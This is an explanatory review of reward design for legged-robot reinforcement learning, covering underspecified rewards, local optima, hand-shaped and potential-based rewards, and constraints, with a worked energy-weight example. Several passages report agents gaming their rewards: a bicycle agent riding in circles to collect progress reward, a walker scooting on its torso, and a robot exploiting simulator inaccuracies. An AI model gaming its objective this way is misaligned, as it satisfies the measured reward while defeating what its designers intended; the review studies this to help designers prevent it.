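# Reward specification for learned behaviours: vague objectives, hand-shaped rewards and imitation, and how much the learned policies vary

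## How one reward function can produce different behaviours

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. The designer writes the reward function, the rule that computes this number from what happens at each step, but doesn't specify how to do the task. Training changes the agent to find behaviour that earns as much total reward as possible.

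Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sees the great attraction of reinforcement learning as letting a designer rate solutions without knowing one in advance. Roy adds that most researchers never face the difficulty of specifying a reward function, because they work on benchmarks that supply one. Anyone who builds something new does face it. Legged robots are a clear example, since a body with a dozen joints can move forward in many ways. A designer who rewards forward movement may get a robot that walks on one training run and a robot that hops on the next, even though the reward function is the same.

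### States, actions and returns

*Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical set-up for training a four-legged robot, in this case the Unitree A1, which weighs about 12 kg. A hundred times a second, the program reads the robot's state, a list of 30 numbers: the position and velocity of each of 12 joints, the roll and pitch of the trunk, and whether each foot is touching the ground. It uses the state and its previous output to compute an action, 12 numbers that give the angle each joint should move to. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Here it is a small neural network, and training changes the network's weights.

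The quantity that training tries to maximise is the expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over everything random in an episode. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Fu and colleagues set it to 0.998. At a hundred steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 82 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for about 14 per cent.

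Training begins with random weights, so at first the robot flails. The algorithm runs the policy many times, adds small random deviations to its actions (exploration), and checks which deviations led to higher returns than expected. It shifts the weights slightly to make those actions more likely, then repeats the process. Fu and colleagues repeated this cycle 15,000 times, over 1.5 billion steps in all. They trained in simulation because this took about a day on one graphics processor, whereas a physical A1 would have needed nearly half a year of continuous walking. They varied the simulated friction, payload and motor strength so that the policy would tolerate some mismatch with reality, then moved it to the robot.

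The random seed and the hyperparameters are not part of the reward function, but they also affect the outcome. The random seed sets the chance elements of a run, such as the initial weights and the exploration. Hyperparameters are settings the designer chooses, such as the learning rate and discount factor. Hyperparameters can change which behaviour is best, as well as how fast the algorithm finds it. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, rewarded a four-legged robot for being at a target during the last second of a six-second episode, and penalised effort along the way. Because discounting makes late penalties count less than early ones, the policy learned to wait and then run for the target at the last moment. The researchers had to add a penalty for standing idle far from the target.

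### Why runs with the same reward diverge

When one reward function produces different behaviours, the reason is usually that some runs get stuck at a local optimum or that the problem has more than one solution. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (Heess, TB and colleagues, 2017) reports signs of both. Three simulated bodies were trained on obstacle courses with a reward that was mostly for forward speed. A two-legged walker confined to a plane and a simple four-legged body each behaved much the same from seed to seed, but a humanoid with 28 degrees of freedom did not. Some humanoid runs differed in learning speed and final score, and Heess and colleagues took this to suggest that the weaker runs were stuck at a local optimum. Other runs scored alike but moved differently, which suggested alternative solutions.

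Alternative solutions exist when several behaviours earn the same return, or returns too close for training to separate. Chance events early in training then determine which one the policy learns. If the behaviours are clearly different, the reward is underspecified.

An underspecified reward can lead every training run to the same unwanted behaviour. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, a 2022 paper on legged robots, attributes the violent vibrations that can appear when the reward covers only the task to underspecification. When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term from their own reward, every policy they trained tapped its feet on the ground at high frequency, a motion that can burn out real motors. The reward did not specify how the feet should move, and some other feature of the set-up, perhaps the simulator's contact physics, produced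 the same motion each time.

A local optimum is a policy that no small change to its weights improves, even though a very different policy would score much better. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) give an example in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. A standard simulated humanoid task gives 5 points for every step on which the figure has not fallen over, so standing still for the full 1,000 steps scores almost 5,000. Their best policies averaged more than 11,500. But policies between standing and running fall early and lose the bonus, and with bonuses of this kind their method found policies that stood still. They avoided this by subtracting the bonus during training. Even then, the humanoid hopped on one leg with some random seeds, and walked backwards or moved in a swirl with others.

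Comparing returns only partly separates the two reasons. If two runs end with clearly unequal returns, the lower one has not reached the best possible return. If the returns are equal, the two solutions may be equally good or equally mediocre. Rudin and colleagues found a case that seems to mix both reasons. Their robot learned to walk in only one direction, and turned its body instead of stepping sideways or backwards. The direction was fixed within each run but random between runs. They attributed this to a very attractive local minimum (a local optimum of an objective being minimised), which is plausible because a policy that could walk in every direction would not have to spend time turning. The robot's symmetry also suggests a tie, in which the choice of leading corner is random because one corner of the body works about as well as another.

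If several behaviours earn the same reward, the designer has to make the reward more specific. Escaping a local optimum requires a better search, and adding reward terms may make escape harder, as the bonus for staying upright did. Heess and colleagues changed the environment rather than adding reward terms, and found that their walker improved faster on courses where the hurdles got gradually higher.

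### Variation between runs and variety within a policy

Suppose ten training runs with the same reward produce ten robots, each with a single gait (a repeating pattern of foot contacts, such as a walk or a trot), and no two gaits are alike. This run-to-run variation is usually a nuisance, because the designer cannot predict what the next run will produce or easily tell whether a change to the reward had any effect. Variety within a single robot, such as being able to walk, trot and hop on command, is often worth having. It is independent of run-to-run variation, since ten robots that can each do all three might be almost indistinguishable from one another.

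*Walk These Ways* (2022) describes a controller for four-legged robots that is designed to produce varied behaviour. It trains one policy on flat ground, where many styles of movement solve the task, and gives it extra inputs for gait, posture, foot swing and speed. An operator can adjust these in real time when the robot meets terrain it never saw in training, such as stairs. Having a range of styles is useful because those that work equally well on flat ground do not work equally well elsewhere. The underspecified task is an asset here because the style depends on the operator's inputs rather than on the random seed.

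*Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) uses one reward function to train a single policy with 11 gaits. The reward mainly tracks the commanded forward speed and penalises unwanted body motion, mechanical power and abrupt changes of action. Its only term for gait style is one for body pitch, added when the robot moves on two legs. A set of coupled oscillators determines the gait by fixing the relative timing of the legs, and training switches between gaits at random so that the policy can handle all of them and the transitions between them.

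### A worked example with one weight

In this invented example, a robot's reward at each step is its speed minus *w* times the energy it uses, where *w* is a weight set by the designer. Three gaits all reach speed 1, using 1, 2 and 8 units of energy per step. The robot can also stand still, which uses no energy.

| Behaviour | Speed | Energy | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.05 | *w* = 0.2 | *w* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
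| Gait A | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Gait B | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −1.40 |
| Gait C | 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −8.60 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We assume that the learner stops as soon as it is within 0.1 of the best score. At *w* = 0 the three gaits tie, so a run may settle on any of them, including C, which uses eight times the energy it needs. At *w* = 0.05 C scores too low, but A and B are only 0.05 apart, so a run may settle on either. At *w* = 0.2 only A is close enough to the best score. At *w* = 1.2 every gait scores below zero, so standing still scores highest.

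Gait A leads gait B by *w*, so B stays within 0.1 of A until *w* passes 0.1. Standing still comes within 0.1 of A once *w* reaches 0.9, and overtakes it at 1. The working range for the weight is therefore between 0.1 and 0.9. Below this range the reward is underspecified, and above it the reward is over-shaped, meaning that a term meant to improve the style of movement has displaced the task. The range also depends on the robot. On a heavier one that uses twice the energy in every gait, it shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.45, and a designer who carried over a weight of 0.6 would get a robot that does not move.

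A local optimum can appear even inside the working range. At *w* = 0.2, a beginner whose movements are as wasteful as gait C scores −0.6, and it can improve by moving less and less until it stands still and scores 0. To reach gait A, which scores 0.8, it would have to go through a period of clumsy, wasteful attempts. Fu and colleagues saw something like the first part of this, when their robot learned to stand still by about the 500th of 15,000 training rounds and then began to move.

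Their reward closely resembles the invented one. It has a speed term of −20 times the gap between actual and target speed, a survival bonus of 20 times the target speed, and an energy term of −0.04 times mechanical power. It also penalises drifting and turning. For a robot that moves straight ahead at or below the target speed, the first two terms add up to 20 times its speed, so the reward reduces to speed minus weighted energy.

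Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, varied such a weight on another four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. To train one policy for a whole range of speeds with a single weight, they measured energy relative to the distance covered. Their formula differs from the invented one, so only the pattern can be compared, not the values of the weight. With a weight of 0, the robot bounced at every speed, with all four feet landing almost together. With a weight of 1, it walked at low speeds, trotted at medium speeds, and above about 1.7 metres per second trotted with all four feet briefly off the ground. Raising the weight to 1.5 made it stop moving whenever the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 metres per second. Liang and colleagues describe the weight as not very sensitive, which seems generous at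 the upper end.

A single weight is easier to set than several, because changing one weight can shift the range of values that work for another. The reward used by Rudin and colleagues has five weighted penalties besides the goal.

Designers have responded in four ways. Some reward only the goal and let training determine how the agent reaches it. Others shape the reward by hand, adding and reweighting terms until the behaviour looks right. A third group records or computes a reference motion and rewards the agent for copying it. A fourth builds the reward from a few general rules with adjustable settings, such as when each foot should be on the ground. All four approaches have to meet the two demands that Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020) set for a gait reward in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*. The reward must be specific enough to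 produce the intended behaviour, and loose enough to let that behaviour adapt to the ground and to disturbances.

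## The case for rewarding only the goal

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto argue in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, that the reward should tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Their example is a chess program, which should be rewarded only for winning. If it were also rewarded for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, it might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. A designer who knows something about good play can put that knowledge elsewhere, for example in the agent's initial policy.

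For a robot, the difference between what the designer wants done and how the robot does it is less clear. In Sutton and Barto's own example, a robot arm earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, minus a small penalty for jerky movement. Jerkiness concerns how the arm moves, but if the arm handles glassware, the designer may care about it as much as about the number of objects. The advice to reward only the goal works best as a test of whether the designer would still want each reward term if the robot already did the job well. A penalty for wasted energy usually passes this test, while a bonus for lifting each foot to a set height usually doesn't.

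Rewards that pass this test tend to be short, which makes them easier to understand and tune. A designer can read a reward with two terms and work out roughly which behaviours will score well. Trying three values for every weight takes 9 training runs with two weights, about 20,000 with nine, and about 3.5 billion with twenty. Nobody runs the full grid for a long reward, so the designer adjusts a few weights at a time and learns little about how the rest interact.

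A reward term that specifies how to do a task can also rule out behaviour the designer would have welcomed. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) trained the humanoid robot Digit to stand still on command. They left out the obvious term, a reward for keeping both feet on the ground, because a robot that is shoved hard may have to step to stay upright, and the term would penalise that step.

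### Simple rewards on difficult terrain

By 2017 most researchers who trained simulated bodies to walk were tuning the reward by hand or deriving it from recorded motion. Heess and colleagues proposed to keep the reward simple and make the environment more demanding. Their four-legged body earned, at each step,

r = v + 0.05n − 0.01‖u‖²

where v is forward speed, n runs from 1 when the body is upright to −1 when it is upside down, and ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared motor commands. Being upright instead of upside down is worth 0.1, the same as an extra 0.1 metres per second, so speed dominates. The formula contains nothing about jumping, climbing or turning.

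The courses required those skills. Each episode had a newly generated course, with hurdles, gaps, ramps, walls to walk around or platforms to duck under. The two-legged walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as its body and to crouch under platforms. The four-legged body learned to climb the obstacles that blocked its way and walk around the others.

Heess and colleagues argued that varied terrain makes a simple reward more informative. On flat ground, a shuffle and a high-stepping run may score alike. On a course with gaps, the shuffle fails at the first gap, so their scores differ more. To test whether the resulting gaits were sturdier, they changed the friction, slope, motor strength or surface and compared policies trained on hurdles with policies trained on flat ground. The hurdle-trained policies did clearly better in some tests. The comparison used representative policies, so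 it doesn't show how much individual runs differed.

Even on varied terrain, the humanoid's gaits differed from seed to seed with the hyperparameters held fixed. Heess and colleagues add that its results were sensitive to the algorithm, exploration strategy, reward, initial weights and rule for ending an episode. The humanoid was the most complex of the three bodies and the only one whose reward had no posture term, so the experiment cannot separate these two possible causes. Heess and colleagues don't claim that varied terrain is enough on its own.

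### Fewer than ten terms

The current form of this view allows the reward to specify some of the method. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, with fewer than ten reward terms instead of the usual 20 or more. They added a term only if they found it necessary.

Two of their terms state the goal, which is to match the commanded walking velocity and turning rate. Two others reward the robot for every step on which it has not fallen and for tracking a target foot height as the leg swings. The rest penalise straying from a default pose, feet that cross or point in different directions, a tilting torso and abrupt changes of action. The terms for foot height, default pose and parallel feet concern how the robot walks, so this reward would not satisfy a strict reading of the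 textbook.

Some researchers still use long rewards. *Shape Your Body* (2026) uses 23 reward terms to train robots with different bodies to walk. Two track the same walking and turning commands, two are bonuses for staying up, and the other 19 are penalties. The two rewards share a goal but differ in how much correction their designers thought a usable gait needed.

With the short reward, training took 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The robots trained on a mix of flat and rough ground while the simulator pushed them every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. Nearly the same reward worked for both robots and for three learning algorithms, although PPO, the slowest of the three, struggled with the frequent pushes. Seo and colleagues took the same minimal approach to copying human motion.

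Short training runs help a designer who wants few reward terms find out by trial which ones are necessary, but they help the designer of a long reward just as much, because each weight takes less time to tune. Seo and colleagues show that fewer than ten terms can be enough for a humanoid that walks outside the simulator, but their experiments don't settle whether a short reward is better than a long one. They varied the learning algorithm, the normalisation, the discount factor and the number of simulated robots, but they report no run with a reward term removed and no comparison with a 20-term reward, and they don't compare gaits between seeds.

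### Velocity and energy only

*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) made such comparisons on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The reward adds terms for matching the commanded velocity and turning rate, and subtracts a penalty for mechanical power. It has no terms for foot height, foot timing or posture.

Kordos and colleagues handle hardware limits outside the reward. If a joint exceeds its limit for torque, speed or acceleration, or the body tilts too far, the algorithm scales down the current reward and all later ones, as if the episode might have ended there. Larger violations reduce the rewards more. The robot also receives a height map of the surrounding ground. They then changed one part at a time and trained each main version with 12 seeds. In the table, cost of transport is energy used per unit of weight and distance, and terrain level is how far the robot progressed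 through increasingly difficult simulated ground.

| Version | Cost of transport | Terrain level | Steps over a hardware limit, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.28 | 3.11 | 0.5% |
| Without the energy penalty | 1.18 | 3.72 | 0.9% |
| Without hardware limits | 1.53 | 2.5 | 53.4% |
| Without the height map | too little walking to measure | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| With added rules on foot timing | 0.43 | 2.65 | 0.9% |
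| Long hand-shaped reward | 0.64 | 3.0 | 13.3% |

The full method produced a trot, in which diagonal pairs of legs move together. Without the energy penalty, the robot bounded and used about four times the energy. The bounding robot reached harder terrain in simulation, but on a real course with a 10 cm step, a 20 cm step and a ramp, it failed all five attempts, while the trotting robot completed four.

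The added rules on foot timing are the most direct test of whether prescribing a method does harm. They set how long each foot should stay in the air and how many feet should touch the ground at once. Under these rules the robot kept bounding, used about 50% more energy than the trotting one, and reached a lower terrain level. Kordos and colleagues tried three settings for air time, and none restored the trot. The rules were constraints, not reward terms, so the result may not apply to every shaped reward.

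The comparison with the long reward is less convincing. That reward had no energy penalty, so a method that minimises energy was likely to use less. Kordos and colleagues answer that the version with foot-timing rules had the same energy penalty as the full method and still used more energy, which shows that the penalty alone doesn't guarantee the efficient gait. The long reward's terrain level is also close to the full method's, so leaving out the gait terms reduced climbing ability little, if at all.

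Across the 12 seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the full method's mean cost of transport was only ±0.01, so the runs probably ended with similar gaits, although two different gaits could be equally efficient. Two other robots, Spot and ANYmal C, learned to trot in simulation when Kordos and colleagues changed only the hardware limits and the energy weight, which they scaled by the robot's mass.

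### What else fixes the behaviour

When Kordos and colleagues removed the hardware limits but kept the same reward, the robot learned to exploit inaccuracies in the simulator. A short reward works only in combination with many other choices, some of which affect the gait as strongly as a reward term would.

The rule for ending an episode is one of these choices. Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, rewarded a simulated two-legged walker for torso speed alone. The walker learned to scoot with its torso on the ground, which earned about the same return as walking. Seo and colleagues end the episode as soon as anything other than a foot touches the ground. Under that rule, a scooting walker would lose almost all its reward, even with no posture term in the reward.

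Random pushes during training affect how well the robot recovers its balance. Van Marum and colleagues first trained Digit with simulated pushes of 200 to 800 newtons that lasted 20 milliseconds, so the strongest had an impulse (force times duration) of 16 newton-seconds. In tests on the real robot, the pushes ranged from about 16 to 107 newton-seconds, and the robot failed several of them. They then trained a new policy with the same reward but with pushes that lasted up to half a second and had impulses of up to 100 newton-seconds along each axis. The new policy passed every test. They had also made each command last longer, but the change in pushes is more likely to have improved the robot's balance.

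The starting pose also matters. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained policies for a simulated walker that began every episode in almost the same pose, and these policies averaged a return of 2,459. When the same policies started from joint angles spread over half of each joint's range, the average fell to 199, a score at which the walker is hardly walking. Policies trained with this wider spread averaged 1,793. All the policies had the same reward. The figures are averages over ten seeds, and they measure return, not gait.

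Seo and colleagues make several further choices of this kind:

- **Symmetry:** they add mirrored copies of the robot's experience to the training data, which favours a gait that treats left and right alike.
- **Action space:** the policy outputs joint positions relative to a default pose, within bounds set by the joint limits. An output of zero therefore holds the default pose, and the search starts close to standing. They later found that training could also succeed without the bounds.
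- **Varied physics:** they randomise mass, friction, motor response and the delay before an action takes effect. A gait that depends on one exact value of any of these scores badly on average.
- **Gradual penalties:** the penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up longer, so that they don't discourage its first clumsy attempts.

The experience an algorithm learns from can also determine which gait it learns. Xing and colleagues used algorithms that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. Without changing the reward, they filled a quarter of the store with movements from a model predictive controller, a program that chooses actions by simulating their effects a short way ahead. The walker then walked upright in all five runs with each of two algorithms. A Go2 that had vibrated its legs under a simple velocity reward learned to trot in all five runs, and it learned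 to bound when they replaced the trotting examples with bounding ones.

This result counts against the idea that a simple reward will produce a sensible gait by itself, but not against using simple rewards. Xing and colleagues kept theirs, and their policy tracked speed more accurately than one trained with 21 reward terms. However, someone still had to design the controller's cost function so that it would trot. Setting up the controller took less than half a day per experiment. The walker did not learn a regular gait when half or more of the stored examples came from the controller.

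Sutton and Barto suggest putting knowledge about how to reach the goal in the initial policy. In *GaitSpan*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from a humanoid policy that could already walk and trained it to jog and run as the commanded speed rose. They warn that reward terms that steady a walk may suppress running. But a good starting policy was not enough, because speeding up the rhythm of the walk did not reliably produce a proper running gait. They therefore added a reward for the compression, rebound and flight of a body bouncing on a spring.

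Their experience suggests that short rewards are limited when one policy has to cover several gaits. Kordos and colleagues met a similar limit, since their robot trotted at every speed. They suggest this may be because their energy penalty, unlike that of Liang and colleagues, does not measure energy per distance covered. If they are right, the reward needs a better energy term rather than more terms.

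### Short and underspecified are different things

The number of terms in a reward does not determine whether it is underspecified. If a robot trying to leave a maze loses one point per step until it gets out, the fastest route scores best. If it instead gains one point for getting out and later rewards are not discounted, an hour of wandering scores the same as a direct exit. Each reward has a single term, but only the second is underspecified. Discounting later rewards would fix it without changing the reward function.

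When van Marum and colleagues rewarded the robot Digit only for its speed and orientation, it hopped on both feet, which satisfied the commands as well as walking would. Four of the five remedies they found added reward terms or inputs, and the fifth tuned the exploration noise without changing the reward. They chose a term that rewards the robot if exactly one foot was on the ground at some point in the last 0.2 seconds, because it was the most reliable and needed no tuning. They then added eight more terms for style and for transfer to the real robot. They could not tell whether they needed these because the basic terms were inadequate or because the algorithm had not fully optimised the basic terms.

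Long rewards can also be underspecified. A reward with twenty terms for the legs and torso still leaves the arms free to flail, and one of the eight terms that van Marum and colleagues added was for the arms. Whether a reward is specific enough depends on the body, the terrain, the rule for ending an episode and everything else that determines which behaviours can score well. A designer who copies Seo and colleagues' reward terms without their pushes, mirrored data and termination rule has copied only part of the specification and may get a different gait.

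## The case for shaping the reward by hand

Van Marum and colleagues started with a reward for speed and orientation, then added nine more terms. Designers add terms because the goal alone may be too hard to learn from, or because the robot may reach it in a way that nobody can use.

If a robot is rewarded only for reaching a target and none of its early attempts gets there, every attempt scores zero and training has no better ones to build on. If reaching the target takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, an agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in a trillion attempts. Rewards for partial progress, such as moving closer or staying upright, let the agent learn well before it first reaches the target. These rewards aren't always enough. Xing and colleagues rewarded a simulated Go2 robot at every step for following a planned roll angle and for turning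 the right way, but ordinary training still failed to produce a barrel roll.

Other robots learn the task but move badly. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid to run with no posture terms in the reward. It ran with its legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns. Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, trained a Unitree Go1 to run as fast as possible. The fastest ordinary policies had no energy penalty, and the researchers judged them unsafe for the real robot. By contrast, the 21-term reward that Xing and colleagues used for comparison gave a stable gait on a physical Go2, although the robot's feet hit the ground rather hard.

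The terms that designers add have become fairly standard. The reward in *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) is typical. Besides matching the commanded velocity and not falling, the robot earns rewards for keeping its trunk upright and at a set height. Penalties on abrupt changes of action smooth its movements, and penalties on torque and on hip, waist and arm motion limit excessive movement. Terms for foot contact and foot height encourage regular steps. *FORGE* (October 2026) still builds its reward this way, with separate groups of terms for the task, the timing of steps, the shape of the gait and general smoothness.

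### How the weights interact

A shaped reward is a weighted sum of terms that the program computes at each step. The table gives eight of the terms that *SSR* (2026) uses for a humanoid.

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded walking velocity | 1.0 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | 0.8 |
| Keeping the trunk upright | 0.5 |
| Keeping the trunk at a set height | 0.4 |
| Not rocking or rolling the trunk | 0.25 |
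| Joint speed | −0.96 |
| Change of action since the last step | −0.12 |
| Change in that change | −0.06 |

Each of the five positive terms has the form exp(−error²/σ), where σ sets how much error the term tolerates. The term equals 1 when the error is zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows. A robot can earn at most 2.95 per step from the five together. If it is told to walk briskly straight ahead, it can earn about 1.95 by standing still, which satisfies every positive term except the first.

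The robot has to walk to gain the remaining 1.0, and walking makes its trunk sway. If the sway reduces the upright term by a fifth, the robot loses 0.1. If the designer multiplies the weight on that term by ten, the robot loses 1.0 from the same sway, as much as it can gain by walking at exactly the right speed. The highest workable weight for staying upright therefore depends on the weight for velocity and on any other reward the robot loses by walking. A larger penalty on joint speed lowers that limit. Doubling all the weights together would leave the best policy unchanged, since only their ratios matter.

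The ratios that work also depend on the robot. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses one set of weights for three similar four-legged robots, the Unitree A1, Go1 and Go2, and a different set for the G1 humanoid. The weight on squared torque is over a thousand times smaller for the humanoid's knees and ankles (0.00000015) than for the four-legged robots (0.0002). Because the torque is squared, a joint that needs twice the torque incurs four times the penalty.

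Designers often tune the weights of ten or more reward terms, which can take several months, according to *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023). Even then, the weights may suit only the algorithm they were tuned with, a problem known as reward overfitting.

### Shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add guidance without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. Higher numbers usually mean that the agent is closer to success. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives its usual reward plus

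F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses when it moves back.

The effect on the return follows from adding up F over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Discounting multiplies the second addition by γ, the third by γ², and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

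The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first part goes to zero if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The total change is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the start state. This holds for every sequence of states, so from a given start state, the shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount.

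If episodes can end, for example when the robot falls, the designer has to set Φ to zero in the final state. Otherwise the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and it depends on how and when the episode ended. With γ = 0.99, this term is still about 60 per cent of Φ(s_T) after 50 steps, but it is negligible after 1,000. Without discounting (γ = 1), the proof also requires that every policy is certain to reach a final state eventually and that the agent can earn nothing more there. Klassen (2016) spells out this condition in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper.

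Suppose that walking and hopping both have a return of 10, standing still has a return of 4, and the start state has a potential of 3. Shaping subtracts 3 from each return, leaving 7, 7 and 1. Walking and hopping remain tied, and both still beat standing by 6. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, and it may affect which of two tied gaits a particular run finds, because it changes the feedback early in training. But it can't make an underspecified reward specific, since the tied gaits still have equal returns.

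How much shaping helps depends on Φ. Ideally, Φ would equal the highest return the agent can still expect from each state. The best action would then earn 0 on average and every worse action less than 0, so the agent could choose well without looking ahead. Nobody knows this function before training, but a designer can estimate it. In one example from Klassen's slides, an agent on a grid loses 1 point per move and goes the intended way about 80 per cent of the time. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives roughly the number of moves still needed, and the negative of that is a reasonable potential.

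### Shaping that changes the task

To favour walking over hopping, a designer needs to add a term that changes the objective, such as a penalty on energy. But that term can also make the wrong behaviour optimal. Ng and colleagues proved that any added term that is not potential-based carries this risk, unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

In an early example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

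In Klassen's example, an agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each move back, the agent loses 2 points on each round trip and has no reason to loop. This corrected bonus is the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal.

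### A benchmark on a humanoid

Jeon and colleagues tested whether potential-based shaping helps on a complex robot. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run, with its arms fixed and ten leg joints under the policy's control. The baseline reward had two terms for the commanded velocity and turning rate, and six for smoothness, torque, joint limits and ending the episode early. They added three shaping terms, for an upright trunk, a trunk height of 0.6 metres, and leg joints that were symmetrical and pointed forward. In one version the robot earned these terms directly at every step, while in another they served as potentials, so it earned only the change from one step to the next. They tuned the weights for each version and trained each version ten times.

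All three versions reached similar performance within 1,000 training rounds. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and reached a slightly higher baseline return, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain in speed marginal. The variance in return between runs was 0.946 with potentials, 1.905 with direct shaping and 2.025 with the baseline alone. With only ten runs each, a twofold difference in variance can easily arise by chance, and these variances measure how much the return differed between runs, not how much the gaits did.

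The clearer difference was in how sensitive training was to the weights. Jeon and colleagues added one shaping term at a time and varied its weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potential-based terms worked across much more of this range. When direct terms had large weights, the robot gave up baseline reward to satisfy them. The term for an upright trunk did the most damage, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The test put direct shaping at somewhat of a disadvantage, since the upright-trunk term's tuned weight was 5 in the direct version and 1 in the potential-based one. At ten times its tuned weight, the direct term was worth up to 50 points per step, while the two command-tracking terms were worth at most 15.

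The potentials in this experiment did not quite have the form that the proof requires. Jeon and colleagues found that learning could become unstable with the discount factor in the formula, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With the discount factor, a robot that holds a perfect posture loses a little reward at every step, because γΦ is slightly less than Φ. Simple algebra shows what the change does:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

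The part in brackets is exact potential-based shaping. The rest is an ordinary direct reward, but with the training discount of 0.99 it has only a hundredth of the weight. This helps explain the robustness, because even with ten times the weight, the direct reward is only 0.1Φ. In principle, even this small reward could break a tie.

It may also have helped with the inward-turned legs, which both kinds of shaping corrected. Exact potential-based shaping cannot change which gait is optimal, and the potential-based policies had a slightly higher baseline return, so the inward-turned gait was probably a local optimum. Jeon and colleagues suggest that it arose because turned-in legs give more sideways stability early in training.

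*MAPL* (2026) reports a larger effect on learning. It trains robots with a reward learned from preferences plus a potential difference. Removing the potential difference slowed learning and made final performance substantially worse on all four locomotion tasks. However, when the researchers added a potential difference to two competing methods, training often became unstable or stopped improving early. They attribute this to poorly structured rewards in those methods. If they are right, the benefit depends heavily on the quality of the potential.

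### Limits in place of penalties

A penalty lets the robot trade damage for speed at a fixed rate. If running slightly faster adds more reward than overloading a joint subtracts, the best policy overloads the joint. Kim and colleagues replaced most penalties with constraints, which set limits that the policy should respect whatever the reward. They kept three reward terms and used more than ten constraints. A barrier in the training objective rises steeply near each limit and pushes the policy back. Limits are easier to set than weights because they have physical units, and a program can read some of them, such as joint angles, from the robot's description file.

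With this method, Kim and colleagues trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot to cross difficult terrain, retuning only one reward coefficient between robots. Some of their constraints still prescribe a style, such as trotting, so the designer has to know which gait suits the robot. Kordos and colleagues found that their robot used more energy with foot-timing constraints than without them.

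*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) keeps the penalties but lets the program adjust their weights during training. The designer sets a threshold for each penalty, such as 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of trunk tilt. With a single penalty, its weight is the square of its size divided by the threshold, and the task reward's weight is 1 minus that. At half the threshold, the penalty has a weight of 0.25 and the task reward 0.75. At the threshold, the task reward has a weight of 0 and the robot learns only to reduce its tilt.

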